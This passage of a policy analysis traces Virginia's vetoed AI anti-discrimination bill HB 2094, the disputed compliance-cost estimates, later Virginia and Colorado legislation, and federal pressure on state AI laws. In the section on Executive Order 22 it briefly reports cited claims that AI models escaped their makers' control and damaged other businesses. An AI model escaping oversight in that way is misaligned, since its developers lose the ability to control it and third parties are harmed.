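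A software company would have gained little by moving its engineers to another state, because its duties under the bill would have depended on whether its product was used in decisions about Virginia residents. But it might have stopped selling the product in Virginia. Youngkin's warning about "the availability of innovative technology" is therefore more plausible than his warning about jobs, although he gave no evidence for either.

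Thierer cited Europe as a warning, blaming regulation for the fact that only two of the 25 largest digital companies by market value were European, while 19 were American. The comparison is weak evidence about HB 2094. Many of those American companies were already very large when the EU's main data protection law took effect in 2018, and Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets and its many languages.

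### Where the cost figures came from

Chamber of Progress produced the most prominent estimate, putting the cost of complying with HB 2094 at $290 million. CIO Dive, a technology news site, dates the analysis to February 2025 and describes the sum as a cost to Virginia's "AI innovators". Kovacevich said the cost would fall on the state's "AI stakeholders", a term that could also include every company using AI, and that each model update would add to it. Neither account gives the number of companies, the cost per company or the version of the bill used for the estimate.

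Kovacevich also valued Virginia's entire AI sector at $1.71 billion. The $290 million estimate is about 17% of that, a surprisingly large share for a bill with so many exemptions, though it may include costs to landlords, employers and other users outside the AI sector. Without the assumptions behind it, the estimate is weak evidence of what the final bill would have cost. Ding thought the industry's figures came close to fraud but did not offer a calculation of her own.

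After the veto, the law firm Jackson Lewis gave a much smaller figure in the National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), writing that the bill would have imposed "nearly $30 million" in costs on AI developers. The figure appears in a paragraph about Youngkin's reasons, so a reader could easily attribute it to him, but it is not in his statement. Ogletree Deakins, in its own National Law Review article, credited the same figure to unnamed "industry analysts". Neither firm explains the figure, which could be the developers' share of the $290 million, or someone may have dropped a digit.

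The Virginia Institute for Public Policy estimated that the bill would cost a small business $10,000 to $500,000 a year and a large corporation more than $10 million a year. It gave no source or method for these figures. Its press release links to the January 27 version of the bill, under which companies might have paid for a bias audit that the final text did not require.

The state's estimate is the easiest to check, but it covers only the state's costs. In the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), dated February 6, the attorney general's office said it would need at least two lawyers and one senior paralegal or investigator. These staff would have cost $425,475 a year from the 2027 fiscal year. Thierer expected their number to grow. He had also observed in January that no state agency had studied what the bill would cost businesses.

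Crenshaw, who had signed the Chamber's letter to Youngkin, later cited a projection by the think tank Common Sense Institute that Colorado's law would leave that state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. Colorado's law covered more systems than HB 2094 did, so the projection does not directly apply to Virginia.

### Reactions to the veto

Free-market and industry groups welcomed the veto. The Pelican Institute praised Youngkin's "prudent courage". Brianna January of Chamber of Progress told CIO Dive that the growth of AI was key to Virginia's economic future. Thierer warned that hundreds of AI bills across the states threatened to create a confusing patchwork of rules, with high costs for small technology companies.

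Maldonado said she was disappointed. In her statement, published by the Transparency Coalition, she said the bill would have ensured that AI "could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care, education and other areas. This overstates the bill, which required reasonable care and exempted much of health care. Jaisimha hoped legislators would return to the issue in later sessions. His organization had never considered the bill perfect. Its analyst Adam Cappio had told Andrews that the bill might shift too many duties from developers to deployers, but he found the deployers' duties reasonable and thought the NIST and ISO standards made clear what companies had to do.

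In EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), law fellow Kara Williams said the group was "pleased to see it vetoed" because the bill had too many loopholes and exemptions to protect people. She urged other states not to copy it. EPIC had already objected when the bill passed, in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025), that it covered only systems specifically intended for consequential decisions and excluded workers from its definition of a consumer.

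Consumer Reports had cited some evidence for this concern from a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which used similar language about AI's role in a decision. The researchers found that very few employers had taken the steps the law required, and they attributed this partly to the definition, which let employers decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. A Virginia company could likewise have wrongly concluded that its software was not the principal basis for a decision. It would then have told applicants nothing, and the attorney general would have had little chance of discovering the mistake.

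The two groups of opponents disagreed about how many companies HB 2094 would affect. If most companies could have avoided the bill as easily as EPIC expected, few would have faced heavy costs, so a compliance cost of $290 million would mean that many were covered. Both complaints could still be partly true, since companies might have paid for legal advice to establish that they owed consumers nothing. Supporters had a related difficulty, because Ding defended the bill as covering systems that decide "with no human input", the narrow scope that the consumer advocates had opposed.

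EPIC's position also carried a risk. The veto left some Virginians without the notices and appeals that even a weak law would have given them, and a better bill would have to pass the same closely divided legislature. EPIC said it was eager to work with legislators on such a bill the following year.

### The vote of April 2

The House of Delegates sustained the veto when the Assembly reconvened on April 2, apparently without a separate recorded vote. The bill's history on LegiPlex (2025), a legislative tracking service, lists "House sustained Governor's veto" with no vote count. VPAP links to the floor votes that passed the bill, but not to any vote on the veto. By contrast, LegiPlex (2025) lists a vote of 50 to 46, with 64 needed, for that day's attempt to override the veto of a minimum wage bill.

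The House tried to override 13 vetoes and failed each time, while the Senate took up none (Schmidt, 2025, *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown*). Democrats knew they lacked the votes and used the day to draw contrasts with Republicans before that year's elections. The bills Schmidt describes concerned guns, voter rolls, wages, marijuana sentences and public employees' unions. HB 2094 had no realistic chance of an override either, since its final House vote had been 14 votes short of two-thirds.

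The General Assembly sustained every veto of a bill that session, according to *Vetoed Legislation Sustained by General Assembly* (2025) in VSBA Legislative Update, a school boards association's newsletter. Youngkin vetoed 157 of the 915 measures that reached him, or about one in six. Schmidt wrote that no Virginia governor had used the veto so aggressively in decades.

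## Later attempts in Virginia and Colorado, and federal pressure on the states

Democrats won the governorship in November 2025 and kept control of the General Assembly, so from January 2026 they could pass a bill like HB 2094 without a Republican veto. Maldonado nevertheless told the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) on November 14 that she would bring back only parts of HB 2094, including some form of impact assessment, and only for health care.

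She said federal threats to block state AI laws had made legislators rethink their approach. She was also cautious about letting people sue, recalling that Democrats had lost full control the last time they had it, after passing many laws quickly. She had moved closer to the bill's critics on audits, saying that too few people knew how to audit an AI system.

It is unclear whether she filed the health care bill. Neither Cardinal News (2026) nor VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) mentions it, although both cover her other AI bills.

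### The threat to broadband money

On December 11, 2025, a month before the session opened, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous AI laws". The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access.

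The threat covered only "non-deployment" funds, the part of a state's grant that remains after it has paid for internet connections, and only as far as federal law allowed. VPM News reported that Virginia's total grant was close to $1.5 billion. Cardinal News reported that more than $800 million was at risk, money the state could use for purposes such as cellular service in areas without a signal.

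Trump also ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws to challenge. The order's targets included laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". The wording about outputs could cover a law like HB 2094, because a developer may reduce discrimination by changing its model's scores.

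An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized. But the order could make a state law expensive to keep, and that prospect influenced Virginia's legislative session.

### Hayes's three tests

Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat, chaired the House committee that handled most of the AI bills. He set three conditions for them:

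1. A bill could not conflict with Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act.
2. If it cost the state money, the budget had to provide for it.
3. It could not endanger the broadband funds.

It would have been hard for HB 2094 to meet them. Virginia would have had to budget for extra staff to enforce it, and a general law on private companies' AI could easily have been labeled "onerous".

The conditions stopped much narrower bills, including some of Hayes's own. Maldonado had expected her chatbot bill to be safe because Trump's order let states regulate child safety. Then the White House warned Utah, a Republican state, about a child-safety bill, she told VPM News. The committee postponed her bill to 2027.

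Most of the measures that passed created studies or advisory bodies. The Assembly voted unanimously to create an AI safety advisory board under VITA and to give the state's Division of Consumer Counsel programs against AI fraud and abuse. Another act, *Chapter 426*, directed the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems, with a report due by November 1, 2026. The legislative tracker PRIA describes the verification standards as meant to prevent personal injury and property damage, so the study does not centre on discrimination.

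| Measure in 2026 | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HB 635 (Maldonado, Democrat) | Companion chatbots that may encourage self-harm or violence | Postponed to 2027 |
| SB 796 (Durant, Republican) | Minors' use of such chatbots | Postponed to 2027 |
| SB 586 (Salim, Democrat) | Health insurers' use of AI in claims | Postponed to 2027 |
| SB 85 | Consumer data protection | Passed the Senate, died in the House |
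| HJ 32 | Study of AI policies at colleges and universities | Passed |
| HB 797 and SB 384 | Study of independent verification of AI | Passed |

Senator Saddam Azlan Salim's SB 586 was the closest of these to HB 2094. It would have made health insurers show how they use AI to manage claims and barred them from relying on AI alone for decisions.

When the committee postponed his bill in February, Salim told VPM News that the concerns about funding were real. But after the session, he told Cardinal News that legislators were using Trump's order as a "smoke screen" while they moved too slowly. He did not believe the bills would have affected the broadband money, and he thought the state's attorney general could have sued if they had.

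No one tested Salim's prediction, but Hayes's remarks partly support his complaint. Hayes told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and that in state policy "it's not always the greatest thing to be first". He might have held back some of them even without the order. Youngkin had made a similar argument for waiting when he vetoed HB 2094, so the objection remained after the governor's office changed parties.

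### The state's own studies

The Assembly's audit commission, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), also studied AI in state government. According to JLARC (2026), its instructions included reviewing other states' AI laws and identifying areas outside government that might need state regulation. In 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had found that this kind of analysis was missing. WTVR (2026), a Richmond television station, reported that the commission's recommendations would have to account for Trump's order.

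An October 2026 report called for more expertise in state government, both to regulate its own use of AI and to write AI laws (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government*). Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia told Dickens they expected the Assembly to act in 2027.

That month a state watchdog also found that VITA, the state IT agency that wrote the standards under Executive Order 30, had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). The finding weakens Youngkin's case for the order even for the state's own agencies, though it describes VITA's work nine months after he left office.

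### Spanberger's Executive Order 22

Governor Abigail Spanberger, Youngkin's Democratic successor, was careful about AI bills during the session. Her office told VPM News that it was working with sponsors to protect workers, keep Virginia attractive to business and avoid losing the broadband money.

Spanberger's language was much stronger by September 18, 2026, when she announced Executive Order 22. Most of the order concerns data centers, though it does not impose a moratorium on their development (Beyer, 2026, *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’*). It also creates an AI task force to draft policies and legislation on job losses, data privacy and cybersecurity (Gatz, 2026, *Spanberger Unveils Sweeping Virginia Data Center Rules, AI Task Force*).

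The governor's chief transformation officer, her counsel and the Secretary of Administration lead the task force. A new AI Policy Planning Unit supports them, according to a passage of the order quoted in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"* (lowkell, 2026), a post on a Virginia political blog.

In *Executive Order 22* (2026), Virginia Governor Spanberger argued that AI companies were rushing ahead and that the federal government "has not met the moment". She cited the companies' own disclosures about foreign actors seeking biological weapons and about models that had escaped their makers' control and damaged other businesses. She noted that some industry leaders were asking for regulation, and argued that states had to do more while Congress did nothing.

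Youngkin, by contrast, had presumed that existing laws were enough. His Virginia AI Task Force later argued that investors and developers already had good commercial reasons to make AI safe, and that the state should regulate only where other approaches were "demonstrably insufficient". Spanberger did not trust companies to act safely on their own and took their warnings as a reason for new rules.

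Youngkin and Spanberger differed largely because they had different dangers in mind. Youngkin rejected a bill about hiring, lending and housing decisions, while Spanberger wrote mainly about weapons, cyberattacks, personal data and lost jobs. Her task force's three subjects do not include discrimination by scoring software. Neither her order nor Youngkin's gives a rejected tenant the right to an explanation from a private landlord.

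On September 23, Spanberger wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, asking for national rules. In her office's announcement, she said that states were leading "within their more limited areas of jurisdiction" (Scott, 2026, *Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Act on Unprecedented AI Risks*). She told the radio station WTOP that Congress's failure to work on a framework was "absolute negligence" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails*). Trump also wanted a national standard, but one that would replace the states' rules, and he was trying to stop those rules before Congress had written its own.

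On October 23 she took another step on security, ordering a statewide plan to prevent and respond to AI-related cyberattacks, according to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026).

### Colorado delays its law, then repeals it

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI law in 2024 but warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to improve it. They could not agree on changes in their 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, they postponed the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

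Before that date, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block the law, and the US Justice Department took xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which both chambers had passed by large majorities. It repealed the state's 2024 AI law before any company had to comply with it and replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094 and the Assembly had left it unchanged, Virginia would have begun enforcing its version of the Colorado law on July 1, about seven weeks after Colorado repealed it.

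The new law covers automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used to make or guide decisions about people. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, companies no longer have to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run risk programs or write impact assessments. They must still tell people about the technology and give them ways to respond to its results.

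| Duty of a company using the system | Virginia's HB 2094 | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice that it uses the system | When the system interacts with a consumer | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Only if the decision used outside data | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
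| Correction of personal data | Only if the decision used outside data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Only if the decision used outside data, and where practicable | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

Developers also keep a duty to give their customers documents on a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, with instructions for monitoring and human review.

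### How the new law compares with HB 2094

Although SB 26-189 is less demanding of companies, it covers more decisions than HB 2094 would have. It applies when an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning only that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The leasing agent who weighs a tenant-screening score against other evidence would therefore be using covered technology in Colorado, but not under HB 2094.

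The new law also expressly protects employees and job applicants, and it covers pay and prices if worse terms would seriously limit a person's access. If an employer rejects an applicant based on a résumé score, she can get an explanation, even if the software used only her résumé. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and may not simply defer to the software.

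But companies no longer have to look for discrimination before they use a system. Explaining to one applicant why a company turned her down seldom reveals that the software rejects women or older people far more often than others, because detecting that pattern requires comparing many decisions. Colorado left this problem to existing discrimination law, under which courts can divide liability between developers and deployers according to their fault. Morrison Foerster noted that compliance with SB 26-189 is not a defense under other laws, which avoids the conflict that Consumer Reports had feared in Virginia.

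The replacement is fairly close to what Youngkin's advisers recommended ten months after his veto. The Virginia AI Task Force called disclosure one of the most effective forms of regulation. Youngkin's objections to paperwork are much weaker against a law of this kind, but his argument that existing laws were enough would still apply.

### Colorado's rules and the lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on what companies must tell people after an adverse outcome. He may also define "materially influence" more precisely. HB 2094 gave Virginia's attorney general no such power. If Colorado's attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. That requirement ends in 2030, and it does not protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

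The lawsuit could delay enforcement further. The court's order also covers replacement laws, and it bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until June 11, 2026, to make that request against the new law, and it signaled in May that it would. If a request is still undecided on January 1, companies will have to give people notices and explanations, but the attorney general will not yet be able to penalize companies that don't.

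### Texas, Connecticut and the influence of the veto

Texas passed a much lighter law in June 2025, effective January 1, 2026. An early draft resembled Colorado's law, with duties for high-risk systems. The final version bars companies from developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. A private employer whose software unintentionally screens out older applicants would probably not violate it. The sponsor introduced this narrower version on March 14, 2025, ten days before Youngkin's veto, so the veto cannot explain the change.

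Connecticut did not enact an AI law until 2026. State senator James Maroney, who had planned the multistate group that Maldonado belonged to, got AI bills through the Senate in 2024 and 2025, but the House did not vote on either.

Colorado delayed and later repealed its AI law after Youngkin's veto, but that sequence is weak evidence that the veto influenced Colorado. Davis Wright Tremaine attributed the repeal to industry pressure, Polis's wish for a simpler law and xAI's lawsuit. Neither it nor Morrison Foerster mentioned Virginia. Fisher Phillips did connect Youngkin's vetoes with the Democrats' plans for 2026, reporting that lawmakers he had blocked saw a new chance to regulate AI. Its account implies that he delayed legislation in Virginia, but not that he changed what other states did. Even Maldonado cited the federal government to explain her narrower plan.

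### Congress and a national standard

A federal budget bill included a moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it. The Senate's draft had tied the moratorium to broadband funding, which Trump also used to pressure states in an executive order five months later.

In 2026 his administration sent Congress recommendations for a national framework to replace what it called a patchwork of conflicting state laws. By late April a House Republican was drafting a bill to create the framework, but nobody had introduced one, according to Cardinal News. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who helped write the broadband program, called the threat to withhold the program's money a "gross overreach of federal power".

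Disclosure also had some Republican support. On April 22 Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, co-sponsored a federal privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, which he said would require companies to disclose their use of AI for "consequential decision making". He also wanted a qualified medical professional to immediately review health insurers' denials of treatment.
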